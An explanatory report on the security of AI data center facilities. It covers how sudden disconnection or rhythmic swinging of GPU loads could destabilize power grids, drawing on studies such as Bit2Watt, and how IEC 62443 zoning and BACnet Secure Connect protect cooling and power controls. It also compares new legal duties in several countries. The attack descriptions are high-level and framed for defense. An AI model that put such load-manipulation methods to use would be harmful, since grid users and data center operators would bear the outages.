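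When a generator fails, frequency falls, and the last resort is to cut off customers. A sudden loss of load raises frequency instead, so other generators have to reduce their output quickly, and Savalia points out that some may already be at their minimum. If frequency or voltage rises too far, protective equipment can disconnect generators, which can turn the surplus of power into a shortage.

High voltage can also cause more load to disconnect, as happened in a larger event on July 22, 2026. PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and other eastern states, reports that a mechanical failure took a line out of service and 2,970 megawatts of data center load switched to backup power. This raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. Total load in PJM's region fell by 3,779 megawatts, from 99,984 to 96,205. The drop was smaller than the two losses combined, perhaps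 because some sites reconnected between them. PJM's operators brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, and they are allowed 30.

### Commanding data centers to disconnect or reconnect

An intruder who controlled enough facility equipment could cause the same loss without a line failure. No such attack is publicly known, and the number of devices is a serious obstacle. NERC describes central UPS units of 2 to 5 megawatts each, so 1,500 megawatts would correspond to 300 to 750 of them, or to at least 375,000 rack-mounted units of 3 to 4 kilowatts. An attacker would therefore need something that commands many units at once, such as management software shared by several campuses or a vendor's remote service. The data centers might suffer little, because their generators would carry the load.

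Reconnecting all the load at once would shock the grid in the opposite direction, lowering frequency and voltage. The 2024 load came back without significant problems, but NERC wants operating agreements to limit how fast large sites reconnect. Song and colleagues report that AESO, the grid operator in the Canadian province of Alberta, limits changes to 10 megawatts per minute, while Denmark's Energinet allows 60. A 300-megawatt site would need 30 minutes to return under the first limit and 5 under the second. If the limit exists only in the site's control software, an intruder there might remove it. A breaker that the utility controls is a better safeguard because it can keep the site disconnected until the grid is ready.

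### Making the load swing in rhythm

An attacker could also disturb the grid with computing jobs that make a data center's load rise and fall. Power can oscillate between groups of generators at certain natural frequencies, and a load that varies at one of these frequencies can build up a much larger oscillation than its size suggests. The damping ratio, ζ, describes how quickly an oscillation dies away. At its natural frequency, a simple system responds about 1/(2ζ) times as strongly as it would to a constant force of the same size, so a damping ratio of 0.05 multiplies the effect by ten. If the ratio is negative, the oscillation keeps growing even if the load stops varying.

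Servers can also reduce the damping. Their power supplies hold power constant, so when the voltage falls they draw more current, which pulls the voltage down further. *Bit2Watt* (Ji, Pan and Xu, 2026) reports that changing the voltage by more than 10% on a cluster of about 100 GPUs changed the power by only about 1%.

Ji and colleagues describe an attack, which they call Bit2Watt, by an ordinary paying customer with no special access. The attacker runs jobs that alternate between heavy and light computation, either with a purpose-built program or inside a normal training job. In their tests on individual GPUs, the power draw swung by 103 to 355 watts more than a thousand times a second.

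They then simulated a 1-megawatt local grid in which 1,000 GPUs made up about a quarter of the load. With solar panels and similar sources supplying 90% of the power, the damping ratio fell from 0.46 when the attacker controlled 200 GPUs to −0.27 with all 1,000, so the simulated grid became unstable. Distortion of the current's normally smooth wave reached 46.8%, against a guideline of 13%, and was still 19.6% when those sources supplied only 10% of the power.

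The simulation is a worst case, because it assumes every GPU switches at exactly the same moment. Its formula also has the load swinging 200 kilowatts either side of 50, so for part of each cycle the GPUs would feed power back into the supply, which real GPUs can't do. Unless the formula is misprinted, the simulation exaggerates the swing.

The hardware test was much smaller, with six GPUs on a test bench that drew about 8 kilowatts. The servers' power supplies absorbed a large part of the fastest swings. The UPS converted some of the rest into slower distortion, and the ripple in its internal voltage rose from 0.45% to 2.82%, above the recommended limit. This is good evidence that a customer's job can disturb a small UPS, but Ji and colleagues report no shutdown or damage.

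In their most alarming result, a simulated disturbance affecting 2% of the load on the European transmission grid set off a cascade that disconnected 1,238 lines and 81% of the load. In an actual event in July 2026, PJM lost 3.8% of its load within a short time and no cascade followed. The comparison isn't exact, because PJM is part of a larger grid and its load dropped rather than oscillating, but it is a reason to treat the European figure as specific to that model.

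### An attack that also needs the inverters

*AIDC Microgrid Vulnerability Assessment Under Computing-Power Coordinated Attacks* (Yu, Zhen and colleagues, August 2026) describes a simulated attack that combines computing jobs with a conventional break-in. The target is an AI data center ("AIDC") on a microgrid, a small local grid with its own solar farm and battery. The attacker uses the AI service as an ordinary customer and sends requests that demand unusually heavy computation. The attacker has also broken into the solar inverters, which feed solar power into the grid, and can alter their control settings by 5% to 10% and read grid measurements.

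Yu and colleagues judged stability by the rate at which a disturbance grows, with a negative rate meaning that it dies away. At one representative moment, the rate was −1.317 per second with the computing attack alone, −0.341 with the inverter attack alone and +0.734 with both, which is fast enough to double a disturbance in a little under a second.

The combined attack's success also depended on timing. Over five simulated days, or 7,200 minutes, it could destabilize the system under at least one plausible combination of sunshine and load in 66% of the minutes, but with high confidence in only 41 minutes. In one of those periods, the inverter's frequency swung between 37.8 and 61.35 Hz on a 50 Hz system. A real inverter would probably disconnect itself well before then, so the simulation is better evidence of a loss of stability than of what would happen next.

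The simulated data center drew only about 20 kilowatts, less than a fifth of what one current AI rack draws. The study modeled the load using electrical measurements from a university data center, but did not test an attack on hardware. It also assumed the attacker had access to the inverters, which would be hard to get, and someone with that access might be able to switch them off directly. The study is still a useful warning that two changes that are harmless on their own can be dangerous together, so testing the computing and power systems separately could miss the problem.

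### How much load one customer could control

Ji and colleagues cite rental prices of $0.39 to $2.99 per GPU-hour, so renting 1,000 GPUs would cost less than $3,000 an hour. An attacker would find it harder to get enough GPUs behind the same electrical connection. A quarter of the load at a 100-megawatt site is 25 megawatts, or about 185 of the 135-kilowatt racks described earlier, holding more than 13,000 accelerators. Few customers could rent that many at one site, and the provider would know who they were. An intruder who took over a large AI company's job scheduler would have a better chance than an anonymous customer.

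Cloud schedulers help the attacker by placing the parts of a large job close together, which they do to speed up communication. But the attacker still has to synchronize thousands of chips. In Ji and colleagues' calculations, timing errors of a ten-thousandth of a second weakened the combined effect of fast swings. Requests to an AI service are even harder to time precisely, since they may wait in a queue or hit a usage limit.

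Slow swings need less precise timing and pass through power supplies more easily. They also resemble the swings that ordinary training causes, which operators already have reason to control. Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA have jointly proposed changing training software, smoothing power use inside the GPU and adding energy storage to the racks, as Ji and colleagues note. These measures would also help against an attacker, provided customers can't turn them off.

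The storage need not be large. Covering a 25-megawatt drop for five seconds takes 125 megajoules, or about 35 kilowatt-hours, while a five-minute UPS battery for a 2-megawatt hall holds about 167 kilowatt-hours. The harder requirement is equipment that can absorb and release power repeatedly. Fast swings would also be hard to notice because rack meters typically take only one reading a second. Ji and colleagues found that dedicated electrical sensors detected the attack much better than routine monitoring.

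The effect of an attack depends as much on the strength of the grid as on the size of the load. The most plausible target is a site that runs mainly on its own solar panels and has a weak grid connection, because its load is a large part of the total and few heavy generators steady the frequency. The same swing in load would affect a grid like PJM's far less, although power equipment inside the building could still be damaged.

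Overloading one building is easier than destabilizing a grid, and researchers have studied it for longer. Xu, Wang and colleagues described the danger in *Power Attack* (2014). Data center operators often sell more power capacity than their circuits can carry, because customers rarely reach their peaks together. If an operator sells 1.2 megawatts on a 1-megawatt circuit, a customer who pushes up its own use while others are busy could trip the breaker. The operator can prevent this by automatically capping each customer's power when the circuit nears its limit. Later researchers applied the same idea to cooling systems with little spare capacity.

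### New rules for large loads

NERC's mandatory standards still don't cover data centers as electrical loads. On May 4, 2026, NERC issued an alert that asked grid planners to collect data centers' UPS settings, reconnection times and limits on how fast their load changes. Its members had until August 3 to respond, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments*.

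Texas moved faster. Its utility regulator approved rules in July 2026, effective August 1, that require data centers to ride through disturbances, or stay connected during brief changes in voltage or frequency (DiGangi, *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers*, 2026). The state's grid operator, ERCOT, also requires detailed computer models to check that sites can comply, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (2026).

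The federal energy regulator, FERC, followed with an order on July 16, six days before the largest event. *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) required NERC to file its first standards for such loads by December 31, 2026, and a plan for further standards by March 1, 2027. Walton (2026) reports in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that the October draft covered computing loads of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kilovolts or more. NERC and PJM each submitted proposals to FERC in November, according to Patel (2026) in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*.

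NERC's first phase covers computer models, connection studies and connection requirements, but it leaves a large gap because it won't set minimum ride-through levels for the whole industry, which need more technical work (NERC, 2026). PJM expects those levels in 2027. Its own proposal, filed on November 16, would apply ride-through requirements sooner, from January 16, 2027, to computing loads of 50 megawatts or more, and give existing sites a year to comply (PJM, 2026). Limits on how fast these loads reconnect would come later.

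Rules that let grid operators reduce a data center's load are less settled. In October, FERC rejected most of PJM's plan to curtail large loads that lacked matching new generation, finding that the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). Other grid operators proposed rules on flexible loads in November (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

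Ride-through rules would make accidents like those in Virginia less likely, but a site that passes every test can still disconnect if an intruder commands it to. The settings that operators now have to share with planners could help, because staff can compare them with those in the equipment and investigate any difference. Load control needs separate protection. Yu and colleagues list false price and grid-congestion signals among the possible ways to shift computing between hours or sites. If many data centers respond automatically to the same signal, anyone who can forge it can change all their loads at once, so each site should verify the sender and limit how fast its load may change.

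## Securing facility controls with IEC 62443 and BACnet Secure Connect

Two standards for facility equipment, IEC 62443 and BACnet Secure Connect (BACnet/SC), are also based mainly on checking who sent a command and limiting what it can do. IEC 62443 is a series of standards for securing industrial control systems, and BACnet/SC is the secure version of BACnet.

A hypothetical 2-megawatt hall with 15 AI racks shows how IEC 62443 and BACnet Secure Connect work. The hall has four coolant distribution units (CDUs), any two of which can cool the racks, and four 1-megawatt UPS units split into separate A and B groups. A building management system (BMS) controls the cooling, and a data center infrastructure management (DCIM) server collects readings. The UPS maker and a cooling contractor both need remote access.

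### Dividing the hall into zones

IEC, the international body for electrical standards, defines a zone as a group of equipment with similar risks and a conduit as the communication between two zones. According to ISA (2020), the automation engineers' society, the owner first defines the system, then divides it into zones and conduits, assesses the risk of each, sets a target security level and documents the result.

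The levels describe the attacker that a zone should withstand. Level 1 covers casual or accidental misuse, and level 2 covers a deliberate attacker with simple methods and general skills. Level 3 assumes sophisticated methods and knowledge of control systems, and level 4 adds extensive resources. The hall could be divided like this:

| Zone | Equipment | Target | Permitted communication |
|---|---|---|---|
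| Cooling A, Cooling B | Two CDUs in each | 3 | Readings to the BMS; setpoint changes from the BMS within fixed limits |
| Power A, Power B | Two UPS units in each | 3 | Readings to the BMS; no commands from it |
| Supervision | BMS | 3 | As above, plus readings to the DCIM server |
| Management | DCIM server | 2 | Receives readings; sends no commands |
| Vendor access | A login server for both vendors | 3 | Each vendor reaches only its own equipment, when staff open the connection |

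The cooling zones need security level 3 because staff have only seconds to respond if the pumps stop. The BMS needs the same level because it can command the CDUs, and an attacker would otherwise use it as the easier way in. The DCIM server can have a lower target only while it can't send commands, so its target has to rise if the owner later lets it switch off UPS outputs.

An intruder in the building management system (BMS) can reach cooling zones A and B even if they have different passwords and separate firewalls. The fixed limits therefore have to sit in the coolant distribution units or in front of them, where the BMS can't change those limits.

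These targets are stricter than usual. *IEC 62443*, a personal reference page, suggests level 2 for most industrial zones and level 3 for some safety-critical ones. An owner can save money by setting a separate level for each of the standard's seven basic requirements, an approach described by the security vendor Trend Micro. IEC (2019) lists these requirements as authentication, control of use, system integrity, confidentiality, restricted data flow, timely response and availability. The cooling zones could have level 3 for integrity and availability but level 1 for confidentiality, because coolant temperatures need little secrecy.

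### What levels 2 and 3 require

Part 3-3 of the series contains the detailed requirements for a whole control system. These are some of the differences that matter most in the hall:

| Subject | Level 2 | Level 3 adds |
|---|---|---|
| People | A separate account for each user | A second login factor for connections from untrusted networks |
| Devices | Devices and software must authenticate themselves | A unique identity for each |
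| Zone boundary | Blocks all traffic that the owner has not allowed | A way to cut off all outside communication |
| Messages | Protection against alteration | Cryptographic protection |
| Backups | Checks that backups work | Automatic backups |

A site can be less secure than its products allow. Some terminal units at the Polish wind and solar farms could check whether firmware was genuine, but nobody had turned the check on.

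Some equipment can't reach its target level. If the hall's CDUs use ordinary Modbus, they can't authenticate the sender of a command and fail even level 2. Cisco's *ISA/IEC-62443-3-3* explains that the standard allows compensating measures in such cases. The owner could put a filter in front of each CDU to block all commands except those from the BMS that are within a safe range. An intruder in the BMS could then change the coolant temperature slightly but not stop the pumps. However, NVIDIA's leak response relies on the BMS to stop a CDU and open the racks' breakers, so the owner would need a separate, well-protected way to do both.

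Security measures can also cause outages. The Indian edition of part 3-3, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Industrial Communication Networks* (2013), states that security measures should not be able to stop essential functions, including emergency procedures. Locking an account after several wrong passwords, though sensible for email, could keep an operator from restarting a pump. A local control panel in a locked room avoids this problem.

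### Who is responsible for what

The series has separate parts for owners, integrators and product makers, according to SEQRED's *IEC 62443*, a consultancy's guide. In the hall, they would divide the work as follows:

- **The owner** sets the target levels, decides which vendors may connect, and keeps the security program running after the installers leave.
- **The integrator** designs the zones, configures the firewalls and the BMS, and shows that the finished system meets the targets. IEC (2013) separates this design work from the owner's job of setting targets.
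- **The product makers** build CDUs and UPS units with features such as individual accounts and signed firmware, and fix flaws that researchers report.

Owners could not have configured a Smart-UPS to reject forged firmware, because APC had not signed its firmware. But in the KNX lockouts, the installers could have set the missing keys. In a rented hall, the landlord usually has the owner's duties, so a tenant who wants level 3 has to require it in the lease.

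### How BACnet Secure Connect works

Ordinary BACnet lets any device on the network send commands. Fisher, Isler and Osborne (2019), in *BACnet Secure Connect*, describe the replacement that their ASHRAE working group developed. If the hall's CDUs and BMS support it, a setpoint change goes through these steps:

1. The owner sets up a certificate authority, which signs a certificate for each device. The certificate ties the device's identity to a public key, and the device keeps the matching private key secret. Every device also stores the issuer certificate, which it uses to check the authority's signatures.
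2. A CDU starts up and connects to a hub, which passes messages between devices. The CDU and the hub exchange certificates. Each checks that the trusted authority signed the other's certificate and that the other holds the matching private key.
3. The two set up an encrypted connection using TLS 1.3. The BMS connects to the hub in the same way.
4. The BMS sends the new setpoint to the hub, and the hub forwards it to the CDU. Devices can also connect to each other directly.
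5. If the hub fails, the devices connect to a failover hub instead.

According to Contemporary Controls, which makes building network equipment, every BACnet/SC device must support failover, but installers have to configure both hubs on each device and check how many connections a hub can handle. Chipkin, a software vendor, says in *BACnet Secure Connect in the CAS BACnet Stack* that an ordinary controller can run a hub, so a separate machine isn't required. The hall's two hubs should be on different power supplies, although they may still share a software flaw.

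A hub can also run in the cloud. The building connects out to it, so the owner doesn't have to open the firewall to incoming traffic. This is safer than exposing a controller, but anyone who takes over the cloud hub gains a route into the building. The AI hall has staff on site, so it can keep its hubs on site too.

### What BACnet/SC does not prevent

An intruder who has only a network connection, such as a laptop plugged into a network socket, can't join a BACnet/SC network without a certificate and can't read or alter other devices' messages. The remaining dangers come from authorized devices.

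*How Digital Certificates are Used in BACnet/SC* (2026) points out that the certificate check doesn't determine which commands a device may send. An intruder in the BMS can therefore still command the CDUs over an encrypted connection. A hacked humidity sensor with a valid certificate might be able to do the same unless the CDU or a separate authorization feature restricts it. Giving Cooling A and Cooling B separate BACnet/SC networks, each with its own issuer certificate, would at least keep a hacked device on one network from joining the other.

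Someone who copies a BACnet/SC device's private key can pose as that device, because its certificate is not secret. Few building products can check whether an authority has revoked a certificate, as web browsers can, so the recommended response is to replace the issuer certificate and give every remaining device a new certificate. In a data hall with 60 BACnet/SC devices, one stolen key means updating the other 59. Theft of the authority's signing key would be worse, because the thief could issue certificates for new devices that the whole network would trust.

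A BACnet router can connect a secure network to older equipment. If a data hall's UPS cards support only ordinary BACnet, messages would be encrypted between the BMS and the router but not between the router and the cards. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that someone with physical access to an older serial cable can still interfere with the devices on it. A router that doesn't filter messages could also carry commands from the older network to the secure one. Contemporary Controls recommends keeping the two networks separate.

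### Why few sites have switched

According to Beckhoff, which makes building controllers, the BACnet standard included an earlier form of encryption from the start, but it went mostly unused. Fisher and colleagues write that previous attempts at encryption failed partly because they did not follow the methods that IT departments already used. BACnet/SC does follow them, but more than 25 million BACnet devices were already in use when it arrived.

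Chipkin, which sells BACnet software, reports in *What BACnet Secure Connect Is* that sites normally adopt BACnet/SC as one section connected to an older network by a router. This fits Claroty's finding that most BMS devices in its survey used insecure protocols. Neither source gives the percentage of data centers that use BACnet/SC.

Certificates also create work that ordinary BACnet doesn't. Manufacturers often have their own tools for updating certificates, which usually don't work on other manufacturers' devices. Siemens' *Creating and Importing Certificates for BACnet/SC* describes how staff generate, sign and import certificates for the company's building software. A newer part of the BACnet standard defines a common method, but it is less widely used.

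IT departments in high-security organizations often insist on replacing certificates at least once a year. If each replacement takes ten minutes, the hall's 60 devices need ten hours of work a year. Ten such halls need 100 hours, and staff must track 600 expiry dates. A device whose certificate expires may lose contact with the BMS, so a CDU must be able to keep pumping without that connection.

### Running the hall without the network

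Cooling has to continue if a data hall loses its control network, whether because equipment fails or because staff disconnect the network to stop an intruder.

Each coolant distribution unit (CDU) should hold a safe flow and temperature on its own, with hard-wired interlocks that don't depend on the building management system (BMS). Staff can test this by disconnecting the BMS during planned maintenance. The site also needs local controls, up-to-date instructions and enough staff to operate the machines by hand. In Sydney, three technicians reached the most important chillers too late.

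A one-way data link, or data diode, lets the DCIM server receive readings but not send anything back. One common design has an optical transmitter on the equipment side and only a receiver on the other, so no software change can reverse the direction. BACnet and Modbus normally work by request and reply, so a computer on the equipment side has to collect the readings before sending them over the link.

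The link would also let the cooling contractor diagnose faults remotely and tell staff by phone what to change. The link can't replace the connection between the BMS and the CDUs, because that connection has to carry setpoints, and it doesn't stop malware that a technician brings in on a laptop.

Offline copies of controller programs shorten recovery, as they did at the smaller Polish heat plant. NCCoE, NIST's applied cybersecurity center, warns that a failed backup can prolong downtime and cause safety incidents. The copies have to match the equipment, because a program saved before someone replaced a pump could make recovery worse. IFMA, the facility managers' association, asks owners in its checklist *17 Steps to Securing Your Operational Technology and Supporting IT Infrastructure* to keep system documentation in line with the current configuration.

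Monitoring the physical process can reveal an intruder who falsifies readings. Coolant removes heat at a rate equal to its mass flow times its specific heat times its temperature rise. Suppose the BMS shows 2.2 kilograms of coolant per second passing through a rack and warming by 5 °C. If the coolant's specific heat is 4 kJ/(kg·K), it is removing 2.2 × 4 × 5 = 44 kilowatts. If an independent meter shows the rack steadily drawing 120 kilowatts, nearly all of which should enter the coolant as heat, at least one reading is wrong.

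This check would also catch replayed readings once the computing load changed. It can't distinguish an attack from a broken sensor, but either would give staff a reason to check the rack.

### NIST's guidance on building automation

In August 2026 NIST published an infographic of quick security steps for owners of building automation systems who have limited resources. NIST published it in response to recent attacks on OT and recommends the same steps for sectors such as water, energy and healthcare.

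NIST's earlier infographic for control systems in general, *Tips & Tactics Control System Cybersecurity*, starts with equally basic steps: putting someone in charge, listing the equipment, building relationships with vendors and changing default passwords. In the example hall, one named person would know when each vendor connects. These steps are a good start, but they don't replace the detailed design that level 3 requires.

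In September NIST released a draft revision of its OT security guide that adds building automation to the introduction and expands the advice on network monitoring. A separate project is meant to identify the controls that different types of building need at different security levels, but NIST (2026) expects it to take several years. Until then, owners have to choose most of these controls themselves.

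### Proposals for high-security AI data centers

NIST's main draft on AI data centers leaves out facility equipment. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) says that complete security must include the operational technology (OT) that manages power and cooling, but leaves OT to a related initiative. NIST did put OT and power on the agenda of a July workshop, *Securing AI Data Center*.

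*Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), from the research institute RAND, proposes purpose-built facilities with much stricter security, which run trained models and protect them from the most capable states. These facilities rely on strict partitioning, one-way data links and formal methods (mathematical proof that critical components behave as specified). They aim for "Security Level 5", which belongs to a different scale from IEC 62443's four levels. The paper's summary focuses on protecting models and data and doesn't mention power or cooling equipment.

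The same techniques could protect the hall's CDUs, but a design that protects secrets well may not run reliably. The slides in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) make this trade-off explicit by describing an AI data center with fixed software, no networking, few people on site and only intermittent availability. The lack of networking would block most of the remote attacks described so far, but few staff would be available to restart a pump by hand, and fixed software would make a flaw in a CDU harder to correct. A site that tolerates interruptions can accept these drawbacks more easily than a commercial cloud can.

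*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, pays more attention to where the equipment comes from. It warns that attackers could tamper with cooling or power systems before they are installed, and recommends a security standard for AI data centers and a shift away from Chinese suppliers for key components. BACnet/SC would accept a CDU with a hidden backdoor because its certificate would be valid. Zones would still help by blocking the CDU's contact with the outside, but they wouldn't stop a backdoor that acted on a timer. Buying the CDUs for Cooling A and Cooling B from different makers would help keep one backdoor from affecting both, though the operator would need two sets of spare parts and training.

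### Which measures are worth the cost

Securing facility controls starts with the cheapest measures. Greig (2026) reports in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* that the attacks on hundreds of US water systems in 2026 mostly involved devices that should not have been online, had default passwords or none, and shared a network with other systems. A practitioner quoted in Facilitiesnet's *Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between IT and Operations* calls closing off internet access to building controls "a low cost". Direct internet exposure is already rare in large data centers, so the equivalent measure there is to keep vendor connections off until staff need them.

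*Your security program knows about the firewall* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey in which few OT security programs closely monitored building systems, and poor knowledge of equipment was associated with longer outages. The survey doesn't prove that monitoring shortens outages, since well-run companies may do better at both. According to WBDG, an online guide to building design, ordinary IT scanning and automatic updates can make building controls fail. Industrial Defender's *How to Maintain Cyber Secure Building Infrastructure* adds that updates often interrupt control and require staff to run equipment by hand. Recording network traffic passively and updating one side of the hall at a time reduce these risks.

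The value of the more expensive measures depends on what the hall does. A ten-hour outage of its 1,080 accelerators wastes 10,800 accelerator-hours, worth about $32,000 at the highest rental price that Ji and colleagues cite. If the hall is one of ten running a training job that stops when any of them fails, the loss is about $320,000. Preventing one such outage every ten years is therefore worth about $3,200 a year if the hall works alone and $32,000 if it is part of the larger job, before counting damaged hardware or harm to customers.

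Given those figures, ten hours of certificate work a year is easy to justify for a new hall, but replacing working controllers just to get BACnet/SC probably isn't. IAPS argues that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later. An older hall would benefit more from filters in front of the CDUs, tested backups and pumps that keep running without the BMS. It could adopt BACnet/SC when it next replaces its controllers.

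## Legal duties when data centers are designated critical infrastructure

Data center owners must follow IEC 62443 and BACnet/SC only if a contract or law requires it. Governments have begun to pass such laws, often after declaring data centers "critical infrastructure", a label for services whose failure would seriously harm the public. The duties to secure a chiller or report a break-in come from separate legislation, not from the label itself. As of December 2026, this legislation is in force in the EU and Australia, Singapore has passed it, and the UK is close to passing it. The United States has only general rules that apply to some operators.

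### The United Kingdom: a label first, duties later

The UK designated data centers as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, giving them the same status as water and energy, according to *Data centres*, a briefing for members of Parliament by Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues (2026). Yet the UK has no minimum requirements for their cybersecurity or resilience, according to the government's own factsheet, *Data centres*, updated in March 2026.

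A UK bill introduced in November 2025 would create legal duties for data centers, but it is not yet law. The House of Commons considered amendments from the House of Lords on November 24, 2026, and the Lords are due to consider the bill again on December 7, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Even if the bill passes, the data center duties will start only when ministers make further regulations.

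As introduced, the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) measures a site by the maximum electrical power available to its computers. It covers colocation sites, which rent space to customers, from 1 megawatt. It covers "enterprise" sites, which a company runs solely for its own computing, from 10 megawatts, enough to power about 75 of the GB300 racks described earlier, or 5,400 accelerators.

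The 2-megawatt hall from the previous section would therefore be covered if its owner rented it out, but not if an AI company owned it and used it only for training. If the AI company rented the hall, the landlord would have the duties. A site that trains models and also serves paying customers is harder to classify, because its "sole purpose" may no longer be the company's own computing.

The bill expressly covers facility equipment. It defines a data center service to include infrastructure for electricity supply and "environmental control", which covers heating, ventilation, air conditioning, and the control of humidity and flames. Operators would have to manage risks to the computer systems that the service relies on, including a BMS.

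Ofcom, the communications regulator, would enforce the duties. The bill originally had Ofcom share this role with the science secretary, but a minister told a Commons committee that government amendments would make Ofcom the regulator (Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026)). Ofcom could inspect premises and impose daily fines for continuing breaches. The bill as introduced caps fines for serious breaches at £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

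### The European Union: colocation but not in-house sites

NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, dates from 2022. Member states had until October 2024 to write it into national law, and many were late. It covers data center service providers that are at least medium-sized, which generally means having at least 50 staff, or more than €10 million in both turnover and balance sheet. For the largest providers, national law must allow fines of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

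The EU's NIS2 Directive defines a data center service to include the facilities for power distribution and environmental control. Implementing Regulation 2024/2690, which applies directly to data center service providers, requires them to protect their sites against failures of electricity, ventilation and air conditioning. They must also set upper and lower limits for environmental conditions and monitor those conditions.

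These passages treat cooling as a utility that might fail and don't address an intruder taking over the computers that control it. NIS2's general duties on access control and network security cover that risk, because its definition of a network and information system includes any device that automatically processes digital data under a program, such as a PLC that runs a pump.

NIS2's preamble excludes data centers that a company owns and operates for its own purposes. The UK bill would go further on this point, although Gowling WLG's *Regulating data centres*, a law firm's guide, describes it as matching Europe's protections. A company that NIS2 covers for another reason, such as selling cloud computing, must still protect the systems it uses for its operations, which could include its own training site.

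A separate EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, applies to the makers of connected equipment. Since September 11, 2026, they have had to give a first warning within 24 hours of any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. From December 2027, new products must have secure default settings and receive security updates. These rules matter for UPS cards and cooling controllers because owners often can't fix the built-in flaws themselves.

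### Australia and Singapore

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 covers a commercial data center if it mainly serves government customers or mainly handles business-critical data for operators of other critical infrastructure. The provider must also know that it has such customers. Whether a building is covered can therefore depend on who rents it, and a company's own training site would generally fall outside this category.

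The act's risk management rules come closest to addressing the attacks described so far. They require operators to manage the risk of interference with essential operational technology and, separately, the risk from remote access to operational control systems. These requirements are broad enough to cover a contractor's connection to a chiller without naming chillers.

An incident in October 2023 gave Singapore a reason to look at data center cooling. A contractor upgrading an Equinix data center there mistakenly sent a signal that closed chilled-water valves. The overheating disrupted the banks DBS and Citibank, and customers could not complete about 2.5 million payments and cash machine transactions.

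On October 7, 2026, Singapore's parliament passed the Digital Infrastructure Bill. *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (Lee, 2026) reports that the law requires licenses for data centers whose computing equipment needs at least 10 megawatts and for cloud providers that earn an average of S$100 million a year from users in Singapore. License holders will have to secure their services, plan for recovery, and report certain incidents to the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). IMDA can impose fines of up to S$1 million or 10% of turnover in Singapore.

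The law addresses risks including misconfigured systems, fire, flood and power cuts. An intruder's change to a cooling setpoint would fit best under misconfiguration or cybersecurity, but how far the duty extends to building controls will depend on detailed codes that are still being written. Those codes may also settle whether a site that serves only its owner needs the license.

### The United States: rules for companies, no designation for data centers

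US policy recognizes 16 critical infrastructure sectors, and data centers are not one of them. *Securing the Stack* (June 2026), a report from the think tank American Security Project, explains that data centers fall under several sectors with different lead agencies, so no agency is responsible for them as a whole. It recommends making AI data centers the 17th sector and setting federal baselines for their security. Grant Geyer, an executive at the security vendor Claroty, makes a similar case in CyberScoop's *Why data centers now belong on the critical infrastructure list* and names power, cooling, building controls and vendor access as weak points.

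Making data centers a 17th critical infrastructure sector would give them a lead agency, but as the UK's experience shows, it wouldn't by itself create enforceable duties. Congress would probably have to create those, and it has been cautious so far. The defense authorization act for 2026 ordered a study, due by December 2026, of how to deter cyberattacks on defense data systems and the infrastructure that supports them. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for high-security data center standards for military and intelligence use, but according to American Security Project, they had not appeared by June 2026.

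Three kinds of reporting rule could still apply to a US operator:

- **CIRCIA**, a 2022 law on critical infrastructure, gives companies 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA. It expressly includes disruption of operational technology. The duty begins only when a final CISA rule takes effect. CISA's 2024 proposal would cover most companies above a certain size in the 16 sectors, so it would depend on the company and not on who uses the data center.
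- **Securities rules** give listed companies four business days to disclose a cyber incident after deciding that it is material to investors. The definition of an information system includes physical infrastructure that the company's electronic systems control.
- **State laws** mostly miss this kind of attack. Data breach laws concern personal information. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but it defines these by what happens to or through the model, such as a loss of control that injures someone.

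Federal cloud contracts and the grid rules described earlier add other duties for some sites. The table compares the main regimes.

| | Status in December 2026 | Power, cooling and building controls | Colocation | A company's own AI training site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Bill near its final stages | Power and cooling expressly; BMS by implication | From 1 MW | From 10 MW |
| EU | In force through national laws | Power and cooling expressly; BMS by implication | Medium-sized and larger providers | Not as a data center service; possibly through the owner's other business |
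| Australia | In force | OT expressly; specific equipment by implication | If it serves certain customers | Generally not |
| Singapore | Passed; detailed rules to come | Power cuts expressly; the rest by implication | From 10 MW | Unclear |
| US | No designation; separate reporting rules | OT expressly in CIRCIA; otherwise by implication | Depends on the company | Depends on the company |

### When an intruder changes the cooling settings

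Suppose an intruder gets into the building management system of a 20-megawatt colocation site and changes the cooling settings. Hundreds of servers shut down automatically to prevent heat damage. Staff restore the cooling after three hours, and the intruder steals no data.

If this happened in the UK today, the operator would not have to report it under the new rules, because they are not yet in force. Once they are, it would clearly be reportable, because the bill covers any incident with a significant impact on the continuity of the service, even if no data is stolen.

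In the EU, the incident is already reportable. Under the implementing regulation, an incident is significant if a data center service is completely unavailable for any length of time or its availability is limited for more than an hour. Malicious access that could cause severe disruption also counts, even if no server has shut down yet.

| | UK, under the bill | EU, under NIS2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The site's operator | The site's operator |
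| To whom | Ofcom, with a copy to the national incident response team | The authority or incident response team in the country of the company's main EU establishment |
| First notice | 24 hours after becoming aware | 24 hours after becoming aware, including whether malice is suspected |
| Fuller notice | 72 hours after becoming aware | 72 hours after becoming aware |
| Final report | No separate deadline | One month after the fuller notice |
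| Customers | After the full notice, those likely to be affected | Without undue delay, where appropriate |

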